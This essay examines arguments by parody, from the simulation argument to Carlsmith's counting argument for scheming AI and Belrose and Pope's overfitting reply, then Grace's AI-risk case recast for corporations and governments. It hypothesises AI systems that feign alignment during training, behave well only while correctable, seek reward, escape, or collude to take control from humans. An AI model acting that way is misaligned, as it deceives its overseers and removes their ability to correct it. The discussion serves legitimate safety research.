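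The externalist objection is harder to answer, and it does not depend on sumans. Thomas gives the example of our universe being over ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably only make it look that way, so a person who knew it really was that way would have good evidence of being human. Thomas quotes Bostrom's response that "illusions are ubiquitous" where most people are Sims, so someone who knows that most people are Sims cannot trust appearances. Thomas tentatively defends a similar view.

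Weatherson takes the opposite view in *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), arguing that a Sim's inability to discover that it is a Sim does not show that humans cannot know they are human. By analogy, after four martinis he cannot tell how much less capable he is than after two, but after two he can still tell that it is safe to walk down steep steps.

### From identical copies to squid-people

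In the same essay, Weatherson offers a rule he finds much more plausible than Bostrom's, that he is equally likely to be any being whose experiences he cannot tell apart from his own. Probably nobody else has exactly his experiences, so if he is human, every being with those experiences is human, and the rule gives him no reason to doubt that he is human. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a series of cases to test whether such small differences in experience can matter so much.

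The argument starts with a hypothetical scientist who has built a scanner and plans to press a red button that will create nine Sims with experiences exactly like the ones she is having now. Carlsmith thinks she should be about 90% confident that she is already one of the Sims, because she believes the world contains ten people with these experiences and she cannot tell which of them she is.

Next, suppose the scanner cannot copy the random specks of light in her visual field, so each Sim sees different specks. She might reason that no Sim will see the speck she has just seen, so she must be the original. But every Sim could reason the same way about its own specks and be wrong. And if a student told her in a note that the scanner now copies specks perfectly, she would have to go from being sure she is human to being 90% confident she is not, which Carlsmith finds silly.

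The differences then become larger:

- Our descendants run vast numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, but no record survives of the books on your shelf, so no Sim sees the books that you see.
- They simulate only people who are far more attractive and happy than any real human.
- They simulate people who see the world in noticeably less detail than we do.
- A world government allows only simulations of squid-people with tentacles, many of whom seem to live early in the history of their own civilisation.

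In the last case, most people will think their hands prove that they are not Sims. But if the specks of light prove nothing, anyone who thinks this has to say where in the series the details started to matter. Carlsmith does not think they ever do. According to his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), simulation arguments also rule out being confident that you are an unsimulated human in a world where most people with experiences of living early in history are simulated squid-people.

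He reasons from what we should have expected before seeing anything. Suppose there is one real Earth and nine simulations of it, and someone in one of these ten places will see a particular shelf of books. Nothing about the books makes them more likely to be on the real Earth than in any given simulation, so they are equally likely to be in any of the ten places. Seeing the books does not change these probabilities, so the chance that you are on the real Earth is one in ten.

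In the squid-people case, Carlsmith compares two kinds of world. In one, humans simulate nine planets of squid-people, who wrongly expect to simulate some other animal. In the other, some other animal simulates nine planets of humans, who wrongly expect to simulate squid-people. If the two kinds of world are equally likely, someone who sees human hands and expects to simulate squid-people is again nine times as likely to be a Sim as not.

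Carlsmith accepts that the squid case is less convincing than the bookshelf case, and suggests this is because the two worlds share only a very abstract description. That description includes the belief that civilisations simulate other animals, but leaves out the belief about which animals they simulate. Govier's problem of finding the core of an argument arises here too, because almost any two worlds would match under a loose enough description.

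Carlsmith is less confident in this reasoning in some cases. Suppose each squid-person sees a small tag in its visual field that reads "you're a sim", and we see no such tag. The tag is a much smaller difference than tentacles, but it bears directly on whether a person is simulated, and it is much less clear that we should consider the two kinds of world equally likely. So even if Carlsmith is right about squid-people, the size of a difference does not settle whether it is relevant.

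### Small steps and single jumps

Bostrom defends his rule in an exchange that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) published on his blog. Bostrom argues that if we knew that everyone with our experiences was a Sim, we could deduce that we were Sims. So as the proportion of Sims rises from 90% to 98%, 99% and 99.9%, our credence that we are Sims should plausibly approach 1 as well.

Schwitzgebel answers by going directly to an absurd case. Suppose 10,000 deluded people have believed they were Napoleon. The real Napoleon should not conclude that he has only a one in 10,000 chance of being Napoleon, because his grounds for the belief are different from theirs. Similarly, as long as one human exists, that person may have grounds for believing they are human that no Sim has.

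Schwitzgebel calls Bostrom's series a slippery slope, but Bostrom replies that it is a continuity argument. He claims only that credence in being a Sim should change gradually as the proportion of Sims does, not that 90% is equivalent to 100%. He asks whether the alternative is to be certain of being a Sim if everyone is one, but certain of being human if even one other person like us is human. People who bet that way, he says, would soon lose their children's college funds. One of Schwitzgebel's readers replied that an externalist can advise Napoleon to bet that he is Napoleon and everyone else not to, and that most people won't go broke if they all follow this advice. Bostrom's series therefore challenges externalists without refuting them, since they expect the right credence to change suddenly when the last human disappears and nobody has a human's evidence any more.

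Small steps require a defender who accepts the first case and rejects the last to say where the change comes. But small differences can add up. If each of eighteen steps lowered the right credence by five percentage points, it would fall from 90% to zero, although no single step would look important. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's series than for Carlsmith's. Bostrom's series changes only a proportion, and his rule determines how much each change should matter, but nobody has a comparable measure for Carlsmith's bookshelves and tentacles.

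A single jump is quicker, but it usually changes several things at once. Schwitzgebel grants that Napoleon differs in important ways from a human among Sims. One difference is that most people who think they are Napoleon could find out otherwise by noticing that no army obeys them. We can remove this difference by giving each of the 10,000 an obedient army and what seem to be memories of winning at Austerlitz. If Napoleon learned about these people, it would be much less obvious that he should stay certain of who he is.

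## Scheming AI and memorising networks: the counting argument

The principle of indifference, which Weatherson attacked in the simulation argument, also appears in a dispute about the motives of future AI systems. Some AI safety researchers worry that training will produce systems that only pretend to share our aims, because so many aims would give a system a reason to pretend. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove that AI systems can never learn from examples.

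### Training, overfitting and scheming

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which compute outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by gradient descent. They measure how badly the network does on some examples, calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, make those changes, and repeat. In reinforcement learning, they give the network's actions a score, called the reward, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely.

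A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. A network that also does well on new examples generalises.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training might produce "schemers", AIs that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a limited period, called an episode, but the AI wants as many paperclips as possible to exist over all time. If it understands that it is in training, and that its developers will change it if it performs badly, it has a reason to collect coins now and wait for a chance to make paperclips.

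An AI can be dangerous without scheming. One that cares only about its reward in the current episode might lie, or even try to escape, to get that reward, but Carlsmith does not count it as a schemer because it has no plans beyond the episode.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith compares the AIs that would get a high reward for collecting coins. Such an AI might want coins, as its developers intended, or something that nearly always comes with coins, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, whereas a schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else in the long term, since collecting coins now would help it get any of them later. So more possible schemers than non-schemers get a high reward and, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It assumes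 that the AI has goals, understands its situation, and would benefit from scheming.

The strict argument improves on a cruder one, in which most possible goals are bad and developers are therefore unlikely to hit on a good one. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars either, but engineers have no trouble building cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith's strict version accounts for developers' ability to select by counting only AIs that already get a high reward.

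Carlsmith still doubts the strict argument, because gradient descent may be more likely to produce some kinds of AI than others even when their rewards are equal. Researchers call such tendencies inductive biases. By analogy, suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picked a restaurant at random, he probably ate Chinese food, but if he prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may not matter much.

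He also gives a numerical example in which there are 2^100 (about 10^30) scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that ratio, provided something about non-schemers makes those steps worthwhile. A very large training run may take more than a million steps.

Carlsmith finds another version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals affects how seriously to take the possibility, but doesn't determine its probability. For example, Carlsmith would need a special reason to take seriously the possibility that an AI performs well in training because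 it wants its developers to get pay rises, since that requires one particular goal.

Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is informal, and suspects that it may move him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, if developers train it with ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

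### The parody about overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) make the counting argument about overfitting instead of scheming. In their version, a function specifies the output for every input.

| | The strict counting argument | The parody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To get a high reward without scheming, an AI needs a fairly specific goal. | To generalise, a network has to compute a fairly specific function. |
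| 2 | A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward. | A network that overfits can do almost anything with new inputs and still fit its training data. |
| 3 | So there are more schemers than non-schemers that get a high reward. | So there are more overfitting networks than generalising ones that fit the training data. |
| 4 | So, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer. | So, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a network that overfits. |

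If the parody's reasoning were sound, learning from examples would be impossible, as a small case shows. Suppose a panel has four switches, and a network has to learn to answer "yes" when the first switch is on and "no" when it is off. The switches have 16 possible settings, and the network is trained on the correct answers for 12 of them. A function that gets those 12 right can give either answer for each of the other four, so 2^4 = 16 functions fit the training data, and only one of them is right everywhere. If all 16 were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 16 chance of learning the rule, and on average it would get half of the new inputs right, the same as tossing a coin. More training examples would not improve its accuracy on whatever inputs remained.

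Belrose and Pope make the same calculation for a real network, which Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828. The network trained on only 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right. If the network were equally likely to learn any of these, it would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of solving any given new problem. So few of these functions solve more than half of the new problems that Belrose and Pope's software rounded the fraction to zero, yet such networks do learn to solve new problems.

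Belrose and Pope report that wider neural networks usually generalise better than narrower ones, and never worse, if researchers adjust the starting parameters to suit the width. Traditional reasoning about overfitting implies the opposite, because larger networks can compute more functions. Many researchers once took overfitting for granted in models with more parameters than training examples. A popular textbook from 2006 illustrates the danger with curves that pass through every data point but are wildly wrong in between.

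Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can compute functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to compute them cannot explain why ordinary networks generalise. They "poisoned" networks by training them to get one set of examples right and a second set wrong. The poisoned networks were almost perfect on the first set, but no better than chance on new examples. In one comparison, an ordinary network got 98.5% of new examples right, while poisoned networks with similar parameters got less than 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary gradient descent avoided the bad networks even though there were plenty of them close to the good one.

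The experiment also shows that gradient descent readily finds bad networks when the developers score them highly. Generalisation therefore depends on what the developers reward as well as on gradient descent.

### Paradoxes of indifference

Belrose and Pope say both arguments go wrong in moving from "there are more networks of this kind" to "training will probably produce one", which relies on the principle of indifference. They say the principle works for coins and dice only because people make these to be fair, and that it fails even for dice if we describe the outcomes differently. For example, if a die were equally likely to stop in any orientation, it would almost always come to rest tilted on an edge or a corner.

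They also mention two well-known paradoxes. One, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, concerns a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. We want to know how likely the next cube is to have sides of 1 cm or less. If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and a cube with 1 cm sides has 1 cm² faces, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes up to 8 cm³ are equally likely, it is 1/8.

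In the other, Bertrand's paradox, someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on a circle. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle between the opposite corners.
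- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2, because the point has to be in the inner half of the radius.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint has to lie within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, thinks the most common response to such paradoxes is to call the principle false. Carlsmith replied that we still need some way to reason when we know very little. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we have no other information, we are inclined to give each resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though no fair random process picked the murderer. He wanted the essay to explain both why this is reasonable and why similar reasoning about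 AI goals is not, but he found no such explanation.

In May 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong applied Bertrand's paradox to AI. A "random" AI, like a "random" chord, is undefined until someone specifies the process that produces it, and counting possible goals is one of many ways to describe the possibilities. Another contributor answered that friendly goals will make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any description that doesn't favour them on purpose.

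The first contributor replied with a parallel argument about animals. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet such animals often have legs, because evolution favoured legs. We do not know how hard it is to find a training process that favours AIs that leave us alive. The contributor still accepted that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers train AIs.

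### Whether goals explain behaviour

Huemer keeps a restricted form of the principle of indifference, which applies only to the quantities that explain the others. If the machine in the cube factory sets the side length of each cube, and the volume follows from that, we should treat the possible lengths, not the possible volumes, as equally likely.

This restriction could give defenders of the counting argument a relevant difference. Suppose an AI has what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", a separate part that holds its goal. The rest of the system works towards whatever is in the slot. The goal then explains the behaviour, so we could treat goals as equally likely without treating functions as equally likely, and the parody would fail.

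Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's view, and also deny that goals are fundamental in the way it would require. On their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. A system that could pursue any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its present goal, so training is unlikely to produce such a system.

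They add that even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If it considered enough plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery.

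The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope see the same mistake in worries about an AI's true goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that catch flies in the situations frogs are likely to meet, and gradient descent likewise only has to produce AIs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

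However, AIs may meet situations that training did not cover, and these situations matter most for scheming. A frog that snaps at dots will go hungry in a laboratory full of black pellets. Similarly, an AI might behave well while its developers can correct it and differently once they cannot. That is a pattern of behaviour, so AIs could scheme even if goals are just patterns of behaviour.

Carlsmith objected that goals do explain some behaviour in a fairly strong sense. For example, people book flights to New York because they want to go there and can see that a flight will get them there. The response was that the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will have goals in an ordinary sense, and that this part of it was a fallback for readers who still accepted some principle of indifference.

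### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended a counting argument, replied that the parody should count parameter settings, not functions. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and many different settings compute the same function. Simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones, because they leave more parameters free to vary.

In the example with the switches, suppose that programs are strings of 20 binary digits and that the correct rule needs only 5 of them. The other 15 digits can be anything, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs compute the correct rule. Suppose each of the 15 wrong functions needs 12 digits, because it has to specify exceptions to the rule. That leaves 8 free digits, so each wrong function has 2^8 = 256 programs, or 3,840 in total. If we picked at random from all the programs that fit the training data, we would get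 the correct rule about 90% of the time, although it is only one of 16 functions.

If we count programs or parameter settings, we need not expect overfitting, but the case for scheming also becomes less clear. It is easy to see that schemers could have a wider range of goals than non-schemers, but harder to see that more parameter settings would produce schemers than non-schemers. Hubinger agrees that we do not understand the space of parameter settings well enough to do this count effectively.

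In an earlier talk, Hubinger compared three kinds of well-behaved AI to Jesus Christ (who wants what God wants), Martin Luther (who follows the Bible) and Blaise Pascal (who behaves well to avoid punishment). He said there is essentially one way to be a Christ, several ways to be a Luther, and a huge number of ways to be a Pascal, since a Pascal can care about anything. Critics pointed out that there must be more than one Christ if we are counting parameter settings. For example, swapping two units inside a network changes its parameter settings but usually not its behaviour.

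Belrose replied to Hubinger that the counting argument for overfitting was meant to be unsound, and that the argument for scheming is just as bad. She had counted functions directly, and she considered Hubinger's alternative, which concerns programs for an idealised computer, irrelevant to neural networks. Both reject inferring what training will produce from the number of functions, but they disagree about whether the argument for scheming depends on that inference.

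### Simplicity without good goals

Another reply accepts that gradient descent favours simple solutions but denies that this makes scheming less likely. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are closely related. In his example, specifying "the goal is helpfulness" takes longer than specifying "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory at that point. The shorter specification leaves the goal to chance, and few of the possible goals are good.

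The two arguments differ in a relevant way. In the switches example, the 12 answers that the network is trained on follow a pattern, and the simplest continuation of that pattern is also right for the other four inputs. But an AI that can scheme will give the right answers in training whether it wants paperclips, staples or helpfulness. The training data fit all these goals equally well, so a preference for simple solutions can make the AI very good at its tasks without giving it the goal its developers wanted.

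Byrnes's reply applies only to AIs that can already plan and deceive. He agrees that counting is evidence *against* a network having those abilities, since most networks lack them, but thinks anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed them. He also grants that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thinks this may be only very weak evidence against scheming. Carlsmith takes it more seriously, and considers it plausible that gradient descent would produce a network that avoids the extra computation, even if that network were a good deal worse in other respects.

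Later comments on the essay discussed an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that lies between memorisation and scheming. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. "Go right" is a simple general rule, so this was not ordinary memorisation, but it was not the rule the researchers wanted. When they placed the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the AI learned to collect it.

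The experiment gives each side some support. A preference for simple rules did not produce the intended goal, but a small amount of varied training did. Byrnes replied that the game-playing AI was far too limited to scheme. Moving the coin during training worked because an AI that always went right lost reward, but a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was.

### Whether overfitting was a reasonable worry

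Belrose and Pope also wrote a parody of the hazy argument. In the parody, there seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid them, we should give substantial weight to overfitting. They reject this conclusion because there is a lot of evidence that networks generalise.

Carlsmith accepted the parallel conclusion. He said that someone who knew nothing about how networks behave *should* have taken overfitting seriously, and that it is not clear they were unreasonable just because it didn't happen. The first attempts to train networks did not always go well. One reader of the essay suggested that the overfitting problem looks easy now because people have worked out how to avoid it, whereas nobody has done this for scheming.

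The two parodies therefore differ in strength. The conclusion of the strict one is that almost every network will overfit, which is false. The conclusion of the hazy one is only that overfitting was a real possibility before anyone had checked, which seems true. A parody with a true conclusion does not refute anything, so Belrose and Pope have a good objection to the strict argument, which Carlsmith had already declined to rely on, but a much weaker one to the hazy argument, which he does rely on. Belrose and Pope replied that the two versions are not very different, since both involve spreading probability fairly evenly over a set of outcomes, and the hazy version is only less precise about which outcomes.

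Carlsmith then asked how much the success of neural networks should change our minds about scheming. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate at one of them. Carlsmith would give a high probability to Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure activities, but that mistake tells us little about what he likes to eat. We would learn more about his taste in food if we had seen him seek out Mexican restaurants in another city that had few of them.

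The evidence against overfitting counts against scheming only if whatever makes gradient descent avoid overfitting also makes it avoid scheming. Carlsmith considers some candidates. Perhaps gradient descent favours networks that behave the same way in training and afterwards, but a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Perhaps it favours simplicity, but then schemers might have an advantage, because they can have very simple goals.

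Belrose and Pope answer the point about simplicity with another parody. They argue that a network that overfits can do something very simple with new inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated, so simplicity favours overfitting. Carlsmith replies that it does not seem simple to follow one pattern for the training data and a completely different one for everything else. In the example with the switches, "yes if the first switch is on" is shorter than the same rule with four exceptions.

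Belrose and Pope also offer direct evidence that gradient descent disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody can stop it.

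The point about shallow networks is much weaker now that many systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The point about small changes is better, but it also applies to many things that networks do learn. For example, a chatbot's answer can depend on a single "not" in a long question. Carlsmith agrees that evidence of this kind matters more than counting, and says that he would happily pay less attention to the counting argument if someone could show that gradient descent disfavours schemers.

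The overfitting parody does not address two other arguments in Carlsmith's report, which concern the path that training takes. In the first, an AI might acquire a goal that merely correlates with reward, come to understand its situation, and then start scheming to protect that goal. In the second, training that improves an AI with a half-formed goal may settle on the nearest goal that earns the highest reward, and since many goals lead to scheming, the nearest one may be among them. In *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5*, he asks why we would assume that training had produced something else if many goals lead to scheming and schemers perform almost as well as possible.

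### The comparison with creationism

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares claims about AI with a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that only one arrangement in 10^77 or 10^150, for example, produces a working protein, and conclude that it could never have arisen by chance. Gyges identifies two mistakes in this argument. Mutations are random, but natural selection is not, because it keeps what works in every generation. Things that work also tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could produce one by modifying the other instead of starting from scratch.

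The same mistakes can make computer learning look impossible. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, any two optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. In the switches example, if all 16 functions are equally likely, every way of guessing the four missing answers gets half of them right on average. But the problems people want to solve resemble one another and are not a random sample of all possible problems.

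Gyges's main target is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky has written that the space of possible minds is enormous and that humans occupy a tiny part of it. In a 2025 book with Nate Soares, he calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours. Gyges takes this to mean that developers are in effect drawing minds at random. Gyges objects that developers start from human data and from existing systems, which they can study before taking the next step. Gyges accuses Yudkowsky of a "doom of the gaps", comparing him to creationists who see God in whatever science has not yet explained.

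This objection is strong against anyone who infers near-certain disaster from the size of the space of possible minds, but weaker against Carlsmith, who counts only the AIs that survive selection. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes that work, but it does not favour one kind of eye over another that works equally well. Likewise, if a schemer and an honest AI get the same reward, reward does not favour either, and the result depends on gradient descent's other biases. Resemblance to humans is not very reassuring, because job applicants and politicians often hide their motives from the people who select them.

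### What training has turned out to favour

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody cannot support so low a number, because showing that the counting argument is worthless would only remove one reason to expect scheming. A reason to expect no scheming would have to come from their evidence about gradient descent, which they describe as brief and leave for a later essay. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% also assumes an AI that has goals and understands its situation, so the gap between the two numbers may partly reflect disagreement about whether ordinary training produces such AIs.

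Researchers have since begun to study directly which motives training favours. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts on mathematical grounds that more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

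This work suggests that training favours some goals over others, but it is not direct evidence of scheming, because an AI that seeks reward in each episode is not a schemer by Carlsmith's definition. In the coin example, wanting the reward itself is one goal among countless others, so it would be extremely rare if all were equally likely. But if training favours reward-seeking, an AI may not learn to want what its developers want, however well networks generalise. Varied training taught Langosco's AI to collect the coin, yet it may teach a more capable AI to look for whatever its grader rewards. A schemer's strategy would also work in many environments, so varied training alone may not prevent scheming.

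## The argument for AI catastrophe applied to corporations

The counting argument covers only how an AI system might come to have goals that its developers did not choose. A full argument for catastrophe also needs reasons to think that such a system would pursue those goals at our expense and succeed. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reconstructed the full argument from her reading and conversations with people who worry about AI. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) She then listed the gaps she saw in it and made the same argument about corporations.

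### The three steps

1. Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it acts to bring about particular outcomes.
2. The outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

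Each step has its own supporting reasons. One reason for the first is that goal-directed systems are useful, because their owners can name an objective and leave the planning to the machine. Training might also produce such systems by accident. A system with inconsistent preferences also has some reason to make them consistent. For example, if it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, it might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with.

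The second step relies on the difficulty of choosing a safe goal. Nobody knows how to describe everything humans care about, and leaving something out might ruin the result. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to gain control of resources that people need. Bad goals can still be useful for a while. An AI whose only objective was to maximise a company's revenue might make money for years before it had enough influence to increase revenue by harming society. Even if developers found a good goal, training might give the system a different one.

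For the third step, Grace describes two possibilities. AI systems might destroy humanity quickly with far better technology and strategy, perhaps after repeatedly improving their own design. Or they might gradually accumulate power and resources, helped by their greater intelligence.

### The same steps for corporations

In the parallel argument, corporations are goal-directed because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Their goals are bad because nobody knows how to write human values into a company's objectives, and a company that pursued only revenue could eventually gain enough influence to harm society. Corporations can also do things that no individual can, so they will take control of the future and make it very bad.

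Grace admits that a couple of parts do not apply to corporations, but does not think they are essential. For example, her rewritten version still mentions machine learning, although people do not use it to create corporations. She concludes that the argument proves too much. It points to real problems with corporations, but people do not generally expect those problems to end humanity.

She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, and that corporations are not intelligent or coherent enough to take over. If so, she says, the original argument has to include these facts and an explanation of why they will not hold for AI.

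One reader thought this was unfair because Grace had written the outline herself, and people who worry about AI had discussed these differences at length elsewhere. A parody can show that an outline is incomplete, but not that nobody can complete it. Grace mostly agrees, since she says that other writers may already have filled some of the gaps. She guesses that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

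### Whether corporations have dangerous goals

A reader of *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023) blamed the managers who run corporations and care only about return on investment, and mocked the idea that a corporation makes its own decisions. Who makes the decisions matters little for the first step of the argument. A large company usually keeps seeking profit when its managers leave, so we can predict much of its behaviour from that goal without knowing who is in charge.

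However, a system can have a goal in a stronger or weaker sense. A utility maximiser always does whatever it expects to score highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. For many such measures, it would have a reason to seize anything that might help. Grace contrasts utility maximisers with systems that push towards an objective without looking for every way to achieve it. Companies are in the second group. The sales department wants lower prices, the finance department wants higher ones, and most employees don't want to work all night for the shareholders.

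So the first step applies to corporations only in the weaker sense of "goal-directed", which does not imply a drive to control everything. Grace suspects that useful AI systems might also be goal-directed only in this sense. An AI might behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, who would not invent machines to manipulate everybody's brain. If she is right, the parody is fair at this step. A defender who expects AI to be much more single-minded than a company has to argue for that separately.

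The second step is harder to judge, because both arguments use "maximise revenue" as an example of a disastrous goal. It has not been disastrous when companies pursue it, probably because no company pursues revenue without limit. A company's managers can go to prison, its customers can shop elsewhere, and its employees have to live in the society that the company affects. An AI with the same goal would lack these limits unless its developers or its surroundings supplied them.

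Developers might be able to give AI systems human values. Grace points out that networks trained on photographs learn to draw convincing faces without leaving out the nose, which a person listing the features of a face from memory might forget. Networks might learn human values from examples just as well. The analogy is imperfect because people can easily tell when a face looks wrong, but they often disagree about whether a plan is good, and they can approve of a plan without noticing that it would do serious harm. This step of the argument therefore depends on what AI systems learn from training, and we can learn little about that from the record of companies.

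### More capable than a person, less capable than humanity

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Large organisations easily meet that standard. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. An AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann would still be much less capable than the whole project.

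The parody weakens the argument most at its third step. If being more capable than any individual were enough to take control of the world, some organisation should have done it already, so this step needs a higher standard of capability.

In a reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued that people will keep building more capable AI systems until some could overpower all of humanity. Competition gives people a reason to continue. For example, if one political party has an AI that places advertisements extremely well, its rival needs an AI that can win against that system, which is a harder task.

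Jenner and Treutlein see no similar way for a corporation to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation employs a small fraction of the world's people, who only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is difficult. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 100 employees form 4,950. Managers can reduce the number of conversations by dividing employees into teams, but then information has to pass through more people.

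AI systems may escape some of these limits. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people need years to become experts, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI. A company that opens a new branch has to find and train staff for it.

Commenters on a copy of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, added that employees have more conflicting interests as a company grows and can refuse to do something objectionable, and that large conspiracies tend to leak. One commenter expected copies of an AI to work much faster than people and to share what they had learned without having to explain it. Companies often act faster than legislators, but competitors, journalists and judges work at roughly the same speed as a company's staff. They could not keep up with a much faster AI unless they used AI too.

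Because of these differences, the parallel fails if future AI systems have the advantages that Jenner and Treutlein expect. But one of their readers parodied their revised argument as follows: the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with just 168 soldiers, and a modern army could probably do it with far fewer, so if weapons keep improving, a single soldier will eventually be able to take over the world.

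The conclusion is absurd because everyone else's weapons improve too, and because soldiers who plan a coup cannot be sure that their comrades will support them. Similarly, people may get better at controlling AI and may use some AI systems to watch others. Growing capability therefore leads to catastrophe only if AI improves faster than the defences against it, and those defences hold only if the systems that people rely on for them do not join the other side.

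This reader conceded that AI systems might cooperate better than soldiers do, especially if they were copies of one another. The reply was that AI will probably improve faster than people learn to manage it. A defender of the third step now has to show that AI differs from soldiers in these two ways, neither of which is certain.

### Governments as a comparison

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum accepted the comparison with organisations but thought Grace had chosen the wrong ones. The contributor argued that we should look at the most powerful human organisations to learn what the most powerful AI systems might do, and that the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any corporation.

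The contributor imagined that we make contact with another Earth, whose people have never formed any group larger than a family. Some of them want to create large organisations to produce more, while others fear a global disaster. It would be a mistake to tell them only about our experience with corporations, because our governments have also built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times.

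The parallel conclusion is much less absurd for governments. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 0.99^80, or about 45%, so the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 does not show that the risk is small. Governments have also seized great power over their populations and caused enormous disasters. But no government has ruled everybody, and none has lasted forever. The contributor concluded that it is unclear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the argument about AI.

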